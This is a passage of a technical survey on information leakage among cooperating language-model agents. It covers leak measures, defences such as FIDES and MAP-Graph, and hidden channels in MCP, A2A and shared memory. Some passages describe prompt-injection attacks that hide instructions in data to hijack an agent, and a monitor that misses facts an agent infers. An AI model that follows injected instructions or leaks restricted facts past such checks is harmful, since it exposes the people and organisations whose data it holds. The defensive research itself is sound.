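| List of sensitive combinations and query history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Consensus | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |
| Repeated votes by a single agent | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |

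For both Qwen and Gemini, the two numbers in the top row add up to 100, so sensitive and harmless requests failed equally often. About a third of sensitive requests failed, probably because the models ordinarily fail that often at multi-step questions, rather than because the facts were protected.

Both defences blocked far more sensitive requests, and consensus interfered less with harmless ones. But GPT-5 did about as well with only a list of sensitive combinations and the query history. For Qwen, a single agent voting several times had nearly the same average score as consensus.

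These defences need someone to specify the dangerous combinations in advance. Consensus also adds links to the communication graph, because the defenders read one another's answers to the questioner. If the records and payments agents used it to keep the bidders' common owner secret, either agent could learn the fact from the shared answers. Consensus is therefore unsuitable when the defenders are also barred from learning the fact.

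### Invented secrets, small teams and automated judges

All four studies use language models to identify at least some leaks, and these models make mistakes. In a test, AgentLeak's detection system wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless text segments and missed 7.4% of leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe their leak rates as lower bounds because of the misses, but false alarms raise the measured rates. A trace with ten harmless segments would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent.

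False alarms matter most when real cases are rare. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's search for reconstructed values, the judge flagged 503 pairs of agents, and a manual check rejected all of them. Some judges were also models under test. MAMA used DeepSeek-V3.1 as both a test subject and a judge, and Patil and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as attacker, defender and judge.

The secrets were mostly or entirely invented, which makes it easier to rule out that a model learned them in training. In a real system, an agent might already know about the company or person involved and need fewer clues. Models may also treat an obviously fictional account number differently from a real one, so the measured rates could be too high or too low for real systems.

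The teams were also small. AgentLeak's main comparison used two agents, MAMA used up to six, and the largest team in the wiring experiments had ten. These results don't show whether leakage still drops with distance in a network of hundreds of agents, where there may be many routes between any two.

### Nearly certain without knowing

A fact can leak partially even if no agent comes to know it in the logical sense. Suppose the reporting agent knows that X owns bidder 1 and considers X and Y equally likely to own bidder 2. It then learns that bidder 2 uses a bank that serves 90% of X's firms and 10% of Y's. The probability that both bidders have the same owner rises from 50% to 90%. A second independent clue of the same strength raises it to 98.8%, and a third to 99.9%.

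The reporting agent still does not know the restricted fact, because Y could own a firm that matches all three clues. The world XY remains possible, so the logical test gives "no" however many such clues the agent receives.

Mutual information measures how much a clue $C$ reduces the uncertainty about a fact $F$:

$$I(F;C)=H(F)-H(F\mid C)$$

Here $F$ is whether the bids have one owner, and $C$ is whether bidder 2 uses the bank. Before the clue, the uncertainty $H(F)$ is one bit. Afterwards, one answer has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, whichever way the clue turns out, so the remaining uncertainty is

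$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47$$

The clue therefore leaks about 0.53 bits.

An average in bits can hide rare runs that reveal the whole fact. Suppose the reporting agent gets, instead of the bank clue, a note that names bidder 2's owner in one run out of ten and is otherwise blank. The note leaks only 0.1 bits on average, but it reveals the fact completely in that one run. Smith (2011) surveys an alternative measure, which is how likely an adversary is to guess a secret correctly in one try. The table compares the measures.

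| Clue about bidder 2 | Average leak | Chance that the best guess is right | Can the agent come to know the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 50% | No |
| Its bank | 0.53 bits | 90% | No |
| A note that names the owner one time in ten | 0.1 bits | 55% | Yes |
| Its ownership entry | 1 bit | 100% | Yes |

The logical test classifies the note as dangerous and the bank as safe, but both numerical measures rate the bank as riskier than the note. If the authority forbids the reporting agent from being even 90% sure of the restricted fact, the authority needs a limit on probability as well as the logical test.

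An agent with a good guess may also be able to confirm it. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's longer conversations, asking another agent to confirm a specific value led to a disclosure 25.9% of the time. Every other kind of turn led to one at most 2.7% of the time.

### How small leaks add up

If the four worlds are equally likely, each ownership entry alone has zero bits of mutual information with common ownership, while the two together have one bit. A rule that allowed any message that by itself carries no information about the restricted fact would therefore allow both entries.

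A designer can instead limit how much each agent reveals about its own private data. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study pipelines in which each agent passes its output to the next. Let $S_i$ be agent $i$'s private data, $O_i$ its output, and $\epsilon_i$ the limit on $I(O_i;S_i)$. Let $L_N$ be the total leak, meaning the mutual information between the last of $N$ outputs and all the agents' private data taken together. If the private data of different agents are independent, the paper shows that

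$$L_N\le 2^{N-1}\epsilon_1+2^{N-2}\epsilon_2+\dots+2\epsilon_{N-1}+\epsilon_N$$

With four agents and a limit of 0.1 bits each, the bound is $0.8+0.4+0.2+0.1=1.5$ bits. Asif and Amiri interpret the powers of two to mean that leaks from early agents grow as later agents process them.

If the public inputs are also independent of the private data, a tighter bound holds. The last agent can reveal at most $\epsilon_N$ about its own data. It learns about the earlier agents' data only through the output it receives, and processing that output cannot add information about them. This gives

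$$L_N\le\epsilon_N+L_{N-1}$$

Under these conditions, repeating this step shows that the total leak is at most $\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_N$, or 0.4 bits in the example.

The total also limits what the final output can reveal about any fact computed from the private data, such as whether two owners match. It does not limit what someone could learn by reading the intermediate messages. In AgentLeak, those messages leaked private data much more often than the final output did.

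Applying such limits requires estimating the mutual information between an agent's text outputs and the private data. Asif and Amiri train a neural network to distinguish real pairs of outputs and private data from shuffled ones, and calculate the estimate from how well it does this. They then train the agents to keep the estimate low. If the network fails to detect a pattern, the estimate is too low, and an agent that appears to meet its limit may be revealing more than the designer allowed.

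## Channels in deployed agent systems that a fixed graph omits

In the wiring experiments, the researchers chose the agents and links before each run. In a deployed system, an agent may find a new tool halfway through a task, start a helper, or save a note that another agent reads a week later. Product documentation describes these as ordinary features, and each violates an assumption of the reachability test.

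### Tools that appear during a run

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a search function, and resources, such as files. The agent's software, called the client, requests a list of the tools and calls the ones the agent chooses. In a communication graph, each server is a node that the agent reads.

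The list of tools can change while the agent is working. The current Model Context Protocol specification, released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), lets a client ask for notices of such changes. The project's *Subscriptions*, a guide for Python programmers, gives the example of a project board with a tool that switches on reporting. When an agent calls this tool, the server adds a second tool that counts finished tasks and notifies every client that asked for notices of new tools. One agent's call can therefore give other agents a source of information they did not have.

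A designer could try to keep the graph up to date by recording these notices, but the record may have gaps. The server does not store notices for a client whose connection has dropped. If several copies of a server share the work and each notifies only its own clients, a change on one copy produces no notice or error on the others. Clients may also reuse an old tool list for a period that the server suggests, so two agents can work from different lists at the same time. Requesting a fresh list at intervals is more reliable, though a tool could still be added and removed between requests.

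A fixed graph can still cover tools that agents load during a run. Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search* describes agents that search a catalogue of hundreds or thousands of tools and load only the ones they need, partly because the definitions of 50 tools can take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. The catalogue exists before the run starts, so if the designer draws a link for every tool in it, loaded or not, the graph stays valid until someone changes the catalogue.

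Tool calls also break the premise that sources do not detect when others read them, because an agent must send a tool a request to read it. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, clients should identify themselves on each request, and the tool's name travels in a header that machines along the way can read without opening the message. A server may also reply to a call by requesting more information, which the client supplies when it repeats the call. A tool therefore usually needs two links, "agent reads tool" and "tool reads agent".

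### Agents that find or start other agents

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents from different companies delegate tasks to one another. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and hand over tasks "without a human brokering the handoff" (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). The foundation now hosts the protocol and lists several uses in production. For example, Huawei's phone assistant Celia hands long tasks to agents inside apps, so installing an app can add both an agent and a link.

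An agent found in this way is hard to draw on a graph. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so the caller sees its card and the progress of the task, but not its tools, memory, model or plans. In Ghumare's example, a planner agent asks a vendor's agent it has not contacted before to work out a route, and the vendor's agent uses further tools inside its own system. A designer can draw the link to the vendor's agent but none of the links beyond it. The caller can also register a web address for updates, so the results may go to a different machine from the one that made the request.

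How much discovery enlarges the graph depends on where the agents look. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working document by researchers at Ericsson, treats discovery as one of an agent's ordinary actions. If the agent decides its tools are not enough for the task, it queries a directory and adds what it finds. Some applications come with a fixed set of helper agents. Others may search the whole Internet, where each tool or agent can refer the searcher to others, which lets the "discoverable surface grow during a task".

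As in dynamic gossip, an agent can learn only what the agents in its connected part of the starting graph collectively know. That part may contain five agents if the helpers are fixed, but with a public directory it contains everyone listed and everyone they can refer the agent to, so the limit rules out very little.

Company directories fall between these extremes. Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* explains how a program looks up a registered agent's address and then calls the agent, and lists separate permissions for the two steps. An administrator could draw the graph from these permissions instead of from a log of past calls, and so include permitted calls that no program has made yet.

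Few public services offered agent cards in mid-2026. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked the hosts in a large catalogue of web services and found 65 providers with a card among the 20,185 hosts that answered. The check could not count agents on private company networks. Habiba and Khan (2025), in *Revisiting Gossip Protocols*, described both MCP and A2A as relying on tools and agents registered in advance. Many operators can still work this way, and a fixed graph may be accurate for a system whose operator lists every server and partner by hand.

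Agents can also create new agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the documentation and source code of five widely used agent products. In the table, "partly" means the feature is incomplete or off by default.

| Feature | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | OpenHands | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts sub-agents | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Connects to MCP servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
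| Keeps memory after a session ends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resumes an earlier session | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Runs on a schedule | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

In the first three products, sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions. Suppose the authority allows only the audit agent to know that both bids have one owner. The audit agent starts a sub-agent to format its report, and the sub-agent can now read both the company register and the payment data, although it needs neither. The take-grant analysis lets an original agent represent everything it creates, which is enough to determine what information could leave the audit agent's part of the system. But the authority must still decide whether the audit agent's permission to know the fact extends to its sub-agents.

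### Hosts that can see who contacts whom

MCP's base protocol has no way to find servers, so a separate public registry lists them. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, collected every address in the registry that agents can reach over the Internet and identified the company hosting each one. Cloudflare hosted 42% of the 1,424 addresses. Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together hosted 75%, and the ten largest hosts together had 92%.

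A host can see which machines contact a server, when they do, and how much data they exchange. If it also handles the server's encryption, it is technically able to read the messages. Dangol excludes this possibility by assuming that only the two ends can decrypt them. Sharing a host does not give servers access to one another's data. For example, the reporting agent and the payments agent could both use tools hosted by Cloudflare without any information passing between them.

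Dangol argues that a company hosting 42% of the addresses sees a large fraction of the links. The crawl cannot establish this because it counted addresses, not agents or the messages they send. If a few busy servers handle most of the traffic, the company that hosts them could see far more of it than its share of addresses suggests, and other companies could see far less. The crawl also leaves out private servers and those that run on a user's own computer. Dangol treats the percentages as indicative because the registry changes quickly and some of its entries are experimental.

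In a communication graph, the host is an extra node that can read the record of contacts. That record alone may reveal a restricted fact. Suppose the audit agent contacts a conflict-reporting service only when two bids have the same owner. A host that knows this practice can infer common ownership from a single contact, even if the agents encrypt the message.

### Memory, files and accounts that agents share

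Agents can also be linked through a store that one writes to and another reads. The earlier analysis gave each shared store its own node, but deployed systems have many stores that a designer might not think to list.

The five products in the table keep memory as files and notes that the agent writes and loads in later sessions. By default, these agents have the full authority of the user who runs them, so if the same person uses Claude Code and Codex CLI on one computer, either agent may be able to read the other's notes unless a sandbox blocks it. Agents can also share information through a software project's instructions. The Agentic AI Foundation also hosts AGENTS.md, a standard format for these instructions. If one agent can edit a project's AGENTS.md file, every agent that later works on the project can read what it wrote.

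Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can also hold information between calls. Under the current specification, a server does this by issuing a "handle", a piece of text that identifies the stored information, which the model passes back in its next call. The MCP announcement lists as an advantage that the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. But an agent can also put the handle in a message or a log. If the server does not check who is calling, any agent that reads the handle can use it, so access can spread through any channel that carries text.

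An agent may learn something from a notice about a file even if it cannot open the file. By default, the Python software for MCP servers lets any caller request notices when a given file changes, including a file it has no permission to read. In the guide's example, the caller cannot see the contents of a payroll file but learns when the file changes. For the bidders, suppose the audit agent writes to a file named "conflicts" only when it finds that two bids have one owner. The reporting agent would learn the restricted fact from a notice that this file has changed.

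The guide shows how to add a check that refuses such requests, but the check runs only when the stream of notices opens. An agent that loses its permission during the run will keep receiving notices until someone ends its connection. A graph that removes the link when the permission expires would therefore be wrong.

Personal agents add data stores that are outside agent protocols. OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026).

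Suppose Ana's Dot adds a note to a calendar that Ana shares with Ben, and Ben has given Muse access to it. Muse can read the note, although neither OpenAI nor Meta set up a link between the two agents. OpenAI's records would show an entry in a calendar, and Meta's would show that Muse read one. Ana may not know that Ben uses an agent. To draw this graph, a designer would need to know which accounts each user has connected and who else can read or write in them, and users can change both at any time.

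### When a service mixes up its customers

Agents from many organisations use the same online services. A designer normally draws each customer's part of a service as a separate node and relies on the service to keep the parts separate. Two incidents show that this separation can fail.

In June 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, told customers about a fault in its MCP server, which lets AI tools read and edit customers' projects. The fault could have shown one organisation's project data to users of the server at another. Asana took the server offline for nearly two weeks, and the fault potentially affected about 1,000 customers.

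The other incident involved a cache, a temporary store that a service uses to answer requests faster. On 20 March 2023, a fault in the software that ChatGPT used to read its cache showed some users the titles of other users' conversations. The fault may also have exposed payment details, such as names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and explained the cause in *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023).

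ChatGPT was a chatbot at the time, but agents depend on caches too. The current MCP specification requires servers to mark lists and file contents as "public" or "private". This label determines whether shared machines along the route may keep a copy for other users. A server that marks a customer's file "public" by mistake could cause the same problem, even if it checks permissions correctly on every request it receives.

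A graph of the intended permissions would have given "no" in both incidents, because it has no link between one customer's data and another customer. A graph with each service as a single node would have given "yes", but it would also give "yes" for every pair of customers even when the service is working normally. Running the test on both graphs at least identifies the "no" answers that depend on the service keeping its customers apart.

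### What agents know before the run

The test requires a list of each agent's starting knowledge, but nobody can write a complete list for a language model, because its weights hold information from training data that its operator may never have seen. Suppose the reporting agent's model learned from an old news article that X owns bidder 1. The agent can then learn that the bids have one owner by reading only the payments agent, even though the designer removed its link to the records agent. Asking the model about bidder 1 beforehand may reveal the problem, but a model that fails to answer one question may still recall the fact when a later document names the firm.

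Web search is easier to represent, since it is a link to a very large store. But the store's contents change daily and can include anything anyone has published about the bidders. If a newspaper names the owner of bidder 2 during the run, the reporting agent can learn the name without reading from the payments agent.

Memory carries facts over from earlier work. The reporting agent might have handled a complaint about bidder 1 last month and saved a note naming the owner. It would then start the new run with half of the restricted fact, even though its permissions and links are the same. Resuming an old session can have the same effect, because it brings back the earlier conversation. An operator can clear the notes and start a fresh session, but the agent keeps whatever knowledge is in the model's weights. Replacing the model changes that starting knowledge without changing any links.

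### A dispute over whether anything passed

People may disagree, even after the event, about whether information moved at all. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a related proof with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and had used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

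Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. Ferreira (2026) reports in *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* that Buckmaster also claims the work with Codex influenced OpenAI's direction. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denies any ties to the other research. According to Live Science, the company says that it did not see the work and that the prompts Buckmaster gave its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Washenko (2026) calls the credit for the result "murky" in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*.

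Both alleged routes lie outside any graph of the 10,000 agents. In one, a person hears about the work and points the agents towards a method. In the other, Buckmaster's prompts affect what the model knows or what OpenAI's staff decide to try. A complete log of the agents' messages to each other might not show either route, because the information would have arrived before the first message.

Pacuit and Parikh's reasoning about the Plame leak does not settle the matter, because a proof, unlike the name of a covert operative, can be found independently by people and machines. The logic also does not distinguish discovery from copying. A theorem is true in every possible world, so a perfect reasoner counts as knowing it from the beginning and cannot learn it from anyone.

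An ordinary fact could have passed between the two groups, such as that two mathematicians were making progress with a particular method. Such a one-sentence hint could save a great deal of searching, but the finished proof might not show that anyone used it. Evidence that this did or did not happen would have to come from records of what OpenAI's staff had heard and when, how the company chose its approach, and what it did with the Codex prompts.

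## Applying the test to a deployment with tools and shared memory

The authority's five agents can illustrate how these hidden channels affect the test. In this version, they also have a shared log and a web tool, and some of the links between them are different. X owns both bidders, and only the audit agent is allowed to know that the bids have one owner.

### Four facts and two ways to settle the question

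| Label | Fact | Who holds it at the start |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | X owns bidder 1 | Records agent |
| $b$ | X owns bidder 2 | Payments agent |
| $c$ | Dana Lee directs bidder 2 | Scheduling agent, which arranges meetings |
| $d$ | X owns every firm that Lee directs | A web page |

The audit agent, the reporting agent and the log start with none of these facts.

The two rules are that $a$ and $b$ together imply that the bids have one owner, and that $c$ and $d$ together imply $b$. To find the minimal sets of facts that settle the question, we start with $\{a,b\}$ and replace any fact that follows from a rule with the facts that imply it. Replacing $b$ with $c$ and $d$ gives $\{a,c,d\}$, and there are no other minimal sets.

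An agent that collects either set can learn the restricted fact. To prevent this, the authority must withhold at least one member of each set. Withholding $a$ is enough, because it is in both. Otherwise the authority must withhold $b$ and either $c$ or $d$.

### The planned run, with and without the log

A program can track the run by keeping a set of facts for each agent and each store. When $i$ reads $j$, the program adds $j$'s set to $i$'s, assuming full disclosure, and leaves all other sets unchanged. It then checks whether $i$'s set contains $\{a,b\}$ or $\{a,c,d\}$. The first table covers agents reading each other directly.

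| Time | Reading | Reader's set afterwards | Settles the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Audit reads records | $a$ | No |
| 10:00 | Audit reads payments | $a, b$ | Yes |
| 11:00 | Reporting reads scheduling | $c$ | No |

Only the audit agent can learn the restricted fact, and it has permission to. The log adds four "reads" relations, where "log reads records" means that the records agent writes to the log.

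| Time | Reading | Reader's set afterwards | Settles the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | Log reads records | $a$ | No |
| 12:00 | Reporting reads log | $a, c$ | No |
| 12:30 | Log reads payments | $a, b$ | Yes, for anyone who reads the log later |
| 13:00 | Scheduling reads log | $a, b, c$ | Yes |

The scheduling agent can now learn the restricted fact, which breaches the restriction. The reporting agent can't, but only because it read the log half an hour before the payments agent wrote to the log. If the noon report ran late enough to come after that write, the reporting agent could learn the fact too.

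At 14:00 the reporting agent searches the web for Lee's name and finds the page that states $d$. It now has $\{a,c,d\}$ and can work out the restricted fact. It has never read the payments agent's entry, so a monitor that searched the reporting agent's context for that entry would find nothing.

The search also gives information to the search service, which receives the query. Under the full-disclosure assumption, the service would gain $a$ and $c$ and could learn the restricted fact too. The actual query contains only Lee's name, so the service learns less than this assumption implies.

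### Every link the tools could create

Every agent except the payments agent has the web tool, which can open any page and submit text to any site, so one agent could post a message that another reads. To allow for this, we add links in both directions between the web and each of these four agents, and we ignore the times. In each round, every agent and store adds whatever its sources had at the end of the previous round.

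| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | $a$ | $a, d$ | $a, c, d$ | $a, b, c, d$ |
| Payments | $b$ | $b$ | $b$ | $b$ |
| Scheduling | $c$ | $c, d$ | $a, b, c, d$ | $a, b, c, d$ |
| Audit | None | $a, b, d$ | $a, b, c, d$ | $a, b, c, d$ |
| Reporting | None | $c, d$ | $a, b, c, d$ | $a, b, c, d$ |
| Log | None | $a, b$ | $a, b, d$ | $a, b, c, d$ |
| Web | $d$ | $a, c, d$ | $a, b, c, d$ | $a, b, c, d$ |

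A fourth round changes nothing, so this is the closure. The next table shows which agents could learn the restricted fact at each stage.

| Agent | Direct readings | With the log | With the log and one search | With every tool link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | No | No | No | Yes |
| Payments | No | No | No | No |
| Scheduling | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Audit (permitted) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
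| Reporting | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The authority can fix this by confining $a$ to the records and audit agents. To do so, it stops the records agent from writing to the log and removes the web tool from both agents. If we rerun the test with every remaining link, the records agent ends with $a$, the payments agent with $b$, and the scheduling and reporting agents with $b$, $c$ and $d$. The test now returns "no" for all four barred agents, regardless of the order in which agents communicate, and the scheduling and reporting agents keep access to both the log and the web.

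### Errors in the graph

Adding a link or a starting fact can only enlarge the sets, so it can change a "no" to a "yes" but never the reverse. Leaving out a link or starting fact that the agents have can therefore produce a wrong "no", and including one they don't have can produce a wrong "yes".

Extra links cause false alarms. Before the fix, the test returned "yes" for the records agent only because another agent might post what it knew on a web page and the records agent might open that page. None of their tasks require this. If it never happens, the authority has removed a useful tool without any benefit.

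A "no" is unreliable if the list of links and facts is incomplete. The repaired design relies on $a$ not being on the web, but company registers are often public. If one page names X as the owner of bidder 1, both the scheduling and reporting agents can learn the restricted fact. The payments agent got "no" at every stage and doesn't read from any other agent, but if its model learned $a$ in training, it knows the restricted fact before the run begins. The test can return "no" whether or not the list omits something like this, so the result can't show that the list is complete.

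A designer can run the test on two graphs, one with only the links that certainly exist and one with every link that might exist. If the test returns "yes" on the smaller graph, the necessary information can reach the agent. A "no" on the larger graph is reliable if that graph leaves nothing out. If the results differ, as they did for the records agent, the answer depends on the uncertain links, so the designer can investigate those first.

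The larger graph no longer helps compare agents when they can all write to and read from the same place, such as through a shared web tool or an editable folder. Each agent can then reach everything that any of them holds, so the test gives the same answer for all of them. That answer is still "no" for a fact that the combined information does not settle, but nobody can list everything on the open web. The designer must then remove either links or facts.

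### Labels that follow the data

The test's "no" is valid for the repaired design only if software blocks the links that the authority removed. A filter like the one Ogundoyin and Ikram built can block a message to the wrong recipient, but only two of the seven channels they recorded, messages and reads from shared memory, had a named recipient. Another approach is to attach the restriction to the data.

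FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), does this by labeling each piece of data with a list of permitted readers. When the agent produces something from several inputs, only people permitted to read all of those inputs may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a summary of both. Before a tool sends data anywhere, FIDES checks that everyone who can read the destination is on the data's list. A second label records whether the data came from a trusted source, so that instructions hidden in a stranger's email cannot trigger a payment.

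In a simple version of this scheme, once a model has read restricted or untrusted data, everything it writes is restricted too. FIDES reduces this problem by storing such data in variables that the main model can pass to a tool without reading. A separate model with no tools can answer questions about a variable's contents, and FIDES can limit the reply to yes or no.

Costa and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals. The attacks hide malicious instructions in data that the agent reads. The table leaves out attacks that the benchmark wrongly counted as successful. Its last column averages results across four simulated settings, including banking and travel.

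| System | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 61% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

The label checks stopped every attack, even for the basic agent, and the variables let FIDES complete more tasks under those checks. But the researchers had marked every data field used in the benchmark's attacks as untrusted, so this result shows that the checks work when the labels are right. A missing label would be as serious as a missing link. The benchmark tests whether attackers can hijack one agent, not whether a fact spreads among several.

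The guarantee covers only data that passes directly from one place to another, not what others can infer from an agent's actions. For example, if the audit agent contacts a conflict-reporting service only when two bids have the same owner, anyone who sees the contact can infer the shared ownership. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing all such inferences would be too restrictive, because it would block nearly every externally visible action after an agent reads confidential data.

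Labels can also fail when a reader has permission for each piece separately. The list for derived information includes everyone who may read all of its inputs, so if the scheduling agent may read both $a$ and $b$, the labels also let it read anything derived from them, including the restricted fact.

The smallest sets can tell a designer which labels to use. For every barred agent and every smallest set, the designer leaves the agent off the list for at least one fact in the set. The following labels work for the bidders:

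- Only the records and audit agents may read $a$.
- Every agent except the records agent may read $b$ and $c$.
- Anyone may read $d$.

The records agent can then get at most $a$ and $d$, and the other barred agents can get at most $b$, $c$ and $d$. If the software enforces these labels on every channel, the barred agents cannot collect either set, whatever links the tools create. But if the designer overlooked another clue, such as a bank account that both bidders use, the labels would not protect that clue.

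### Access rules on a shared memory

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies access rules to a memory that serves many users and agents. It represents permissions, which can change over time, as graphs linking users, agents and resources. The system has private and shared stores. Each item carries a permanent record of which agents contributed to it, which resources they used and when. When an agent requests an item, the system checks current permissions and returns a filtered version.

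In the communication graph, a read-permission check removes the link between an agent and an item it may not read. The check has the same weakness as labels, because an agent allowed to read two items can combine them.

In other systems, the model itself applies the rules. *GateMem* (2026) is a benchmark for assistants that share one memory among many people in a hospital, office, school or household. It has 91 long conversations, with an average of 13 people in each. Its 2,218 questions test whether the assistant answers permitted questions, withholds restricted information and stops using deleted information. The assistant is given the access rules and the identity of the person asking.

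An assistant failed an access test if it revealed protected information or did not refuse or redact its answer when it should have. When GPT-5.4 had the whole conversation in its context, it failed 10% of the tests in the medical setting and 34% in the office setting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failure rates ranged from 8% to 19% across the four settings.

Retrieving only relevant records, along with information about who may see them, cut GPT-5.4's failure rate in the office setting from 34% to 20%. In the medical setting, the failure rate stayed at about 10%, while the share of legitimate questions answered correctly fell from 91% to 37%.

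In a closer analysis of GPT-4o-mini's medical failures, indirect questions often caused the leaks. In one case, a patient's relative asked whether a chart was for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection. One memory system marked its answer as redacted but still named the type of chart.

If a model can read the whole store and decides what to pass on, the designer should link every user to the whole store in the graph, even if the model has instructions not to reveal certain records. Only a check that runs before the model receives a record removes the link.

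Software may also appear to filter results when it doesn't. *Cross-agent memory sharing*, a documentation page from the database company Neo4j, warns that one message search accepts a session identifier but doesn't limit the results to that session. A designer who assumed that it did would wrongly leave a link out of the analysis.

### Records of where a memory came from

A summary can reveal private information even if nothing in it identifies the source. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore records which sources and earlier memories each new memory came from. Only agents permitted to read all the recorded sources may read the new memory. Under the labels above, only the audit agent may read a summary it writes from $a$ and $b$.

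MAP-Graph removes forbidden memories before it ranks the rest by relevance and trust. Before the agents act, it rechecks the memories that support the action, with stricter requirements for riskier actions. Wang and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 invented tasks in business, software and research, using the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| System | Observed unauthorised reads that succeeded | Task success |
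|---|---|---|
| Shared memory with no access rules | 100% | 67.3% |
| Adapted version of *Collaborative Memory* | 43.1% | 69.1% |
| Rules based on each memory's own details | 43.1% | 74.7% |
| MAP-Graph | 0% | 95.0% |
| MAP-Graph without its permission filter | 100% | 96.0% |

When an action should not go ahead, any safe intervention counts as task success, even if it is not the exact response the benchmark specified. MAP-Graph gave the exact response 72.7% of the time. The figure for *Collaborative Memory* may not reflect the original system, because the adaptation relied on visibility settings, while the original also keeps a history for each item.

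Removing the permission filter slightly increased task success because agents had more information and the later check still blocked most forbidden actions. But every observed attempt to read a restricted memory succeeded. If the memory contains a restricted fact, reading it may already be a breach, which a later check cannot reverse.

The records also have gaps. If a new memory has no recorded source with a reader list, MAP-Graph lets every agent in the task read it. For example, if the payments agent's model learned $a$ in training and the agent writes it to memory, the scheduling agent can read $a$ even though the authority restricted the original entry.

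MAP-Graph can also restrict too much, because a new memory inherits the limits on everything the agent retrieved, whether or not the agent used it. This is hard to avoid because it is hard to trace which retrieved memories an agent used. In their benchmark on false statements in shared memory, Li and colleagues could tell from the store's log what an agent had retrieved, but not which statement it then repeated. When asked to declare their sources, the agents gave incomplete answers.

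As with FIDES, an agent that is allowed to read $a$ and $b$ separately is also allowed to read whatever follows from them. MAP-Graph clears its memory after each task, so the experiments do not show how reliable the records remain over months of use.

### Epistemic logic in language-model systems

*Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Shan, Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses possible worlds to control what a group of agents does. Three agents read the same security advisory and fill in a form, marking a field "unknown" if the evidence is missing. A program merges their answers into one record and lists every way of filling the unresolved fields. It authorises an action only if a fixed policy gives that action in every case.

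In one example, two of three agents report that attackers have a working exploit, and the third reports "unknown". A majority vote records the exploit as confirmed, and the policy calls for an immediate patch. If the record keeps the disagreement instead, the policy could call for any of three actions, so the system takes none of them.

Shan and colleagues compared ways of merging the answers on 36 recorded cases, 12 of which called for no action. Keeping every disagreement led to no wrongly authorised actions and a decision in 17 of the other 24 cases. Majority voting led to one wrongly authorised action and 20 decisions, so the difference in safety comes from a single case.

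This method determines whether a shared record justifies an action. It controls who may write to the record, and it blocked all 72 unauthorised writes in a test, but it does not calculate which agents could learn or infer a fact by reading the record. Shan and colleagues state that they propose no new epistemic logic and do not claim to prevent information leaks in general. The roles are also fixed, so the method does not cover links that appear during a run.

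The proposal in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, September 2026) is closer to the reachability test. It applies the logic of gossip to calls that a language model suggests. A separate program keeps an exact record of who holds which secret and allows a call only if a stated condition is true. For example, if the condition were that agent $a$ does not yet have agent $b$'s secret, the program would allow their first call and refuse a second.

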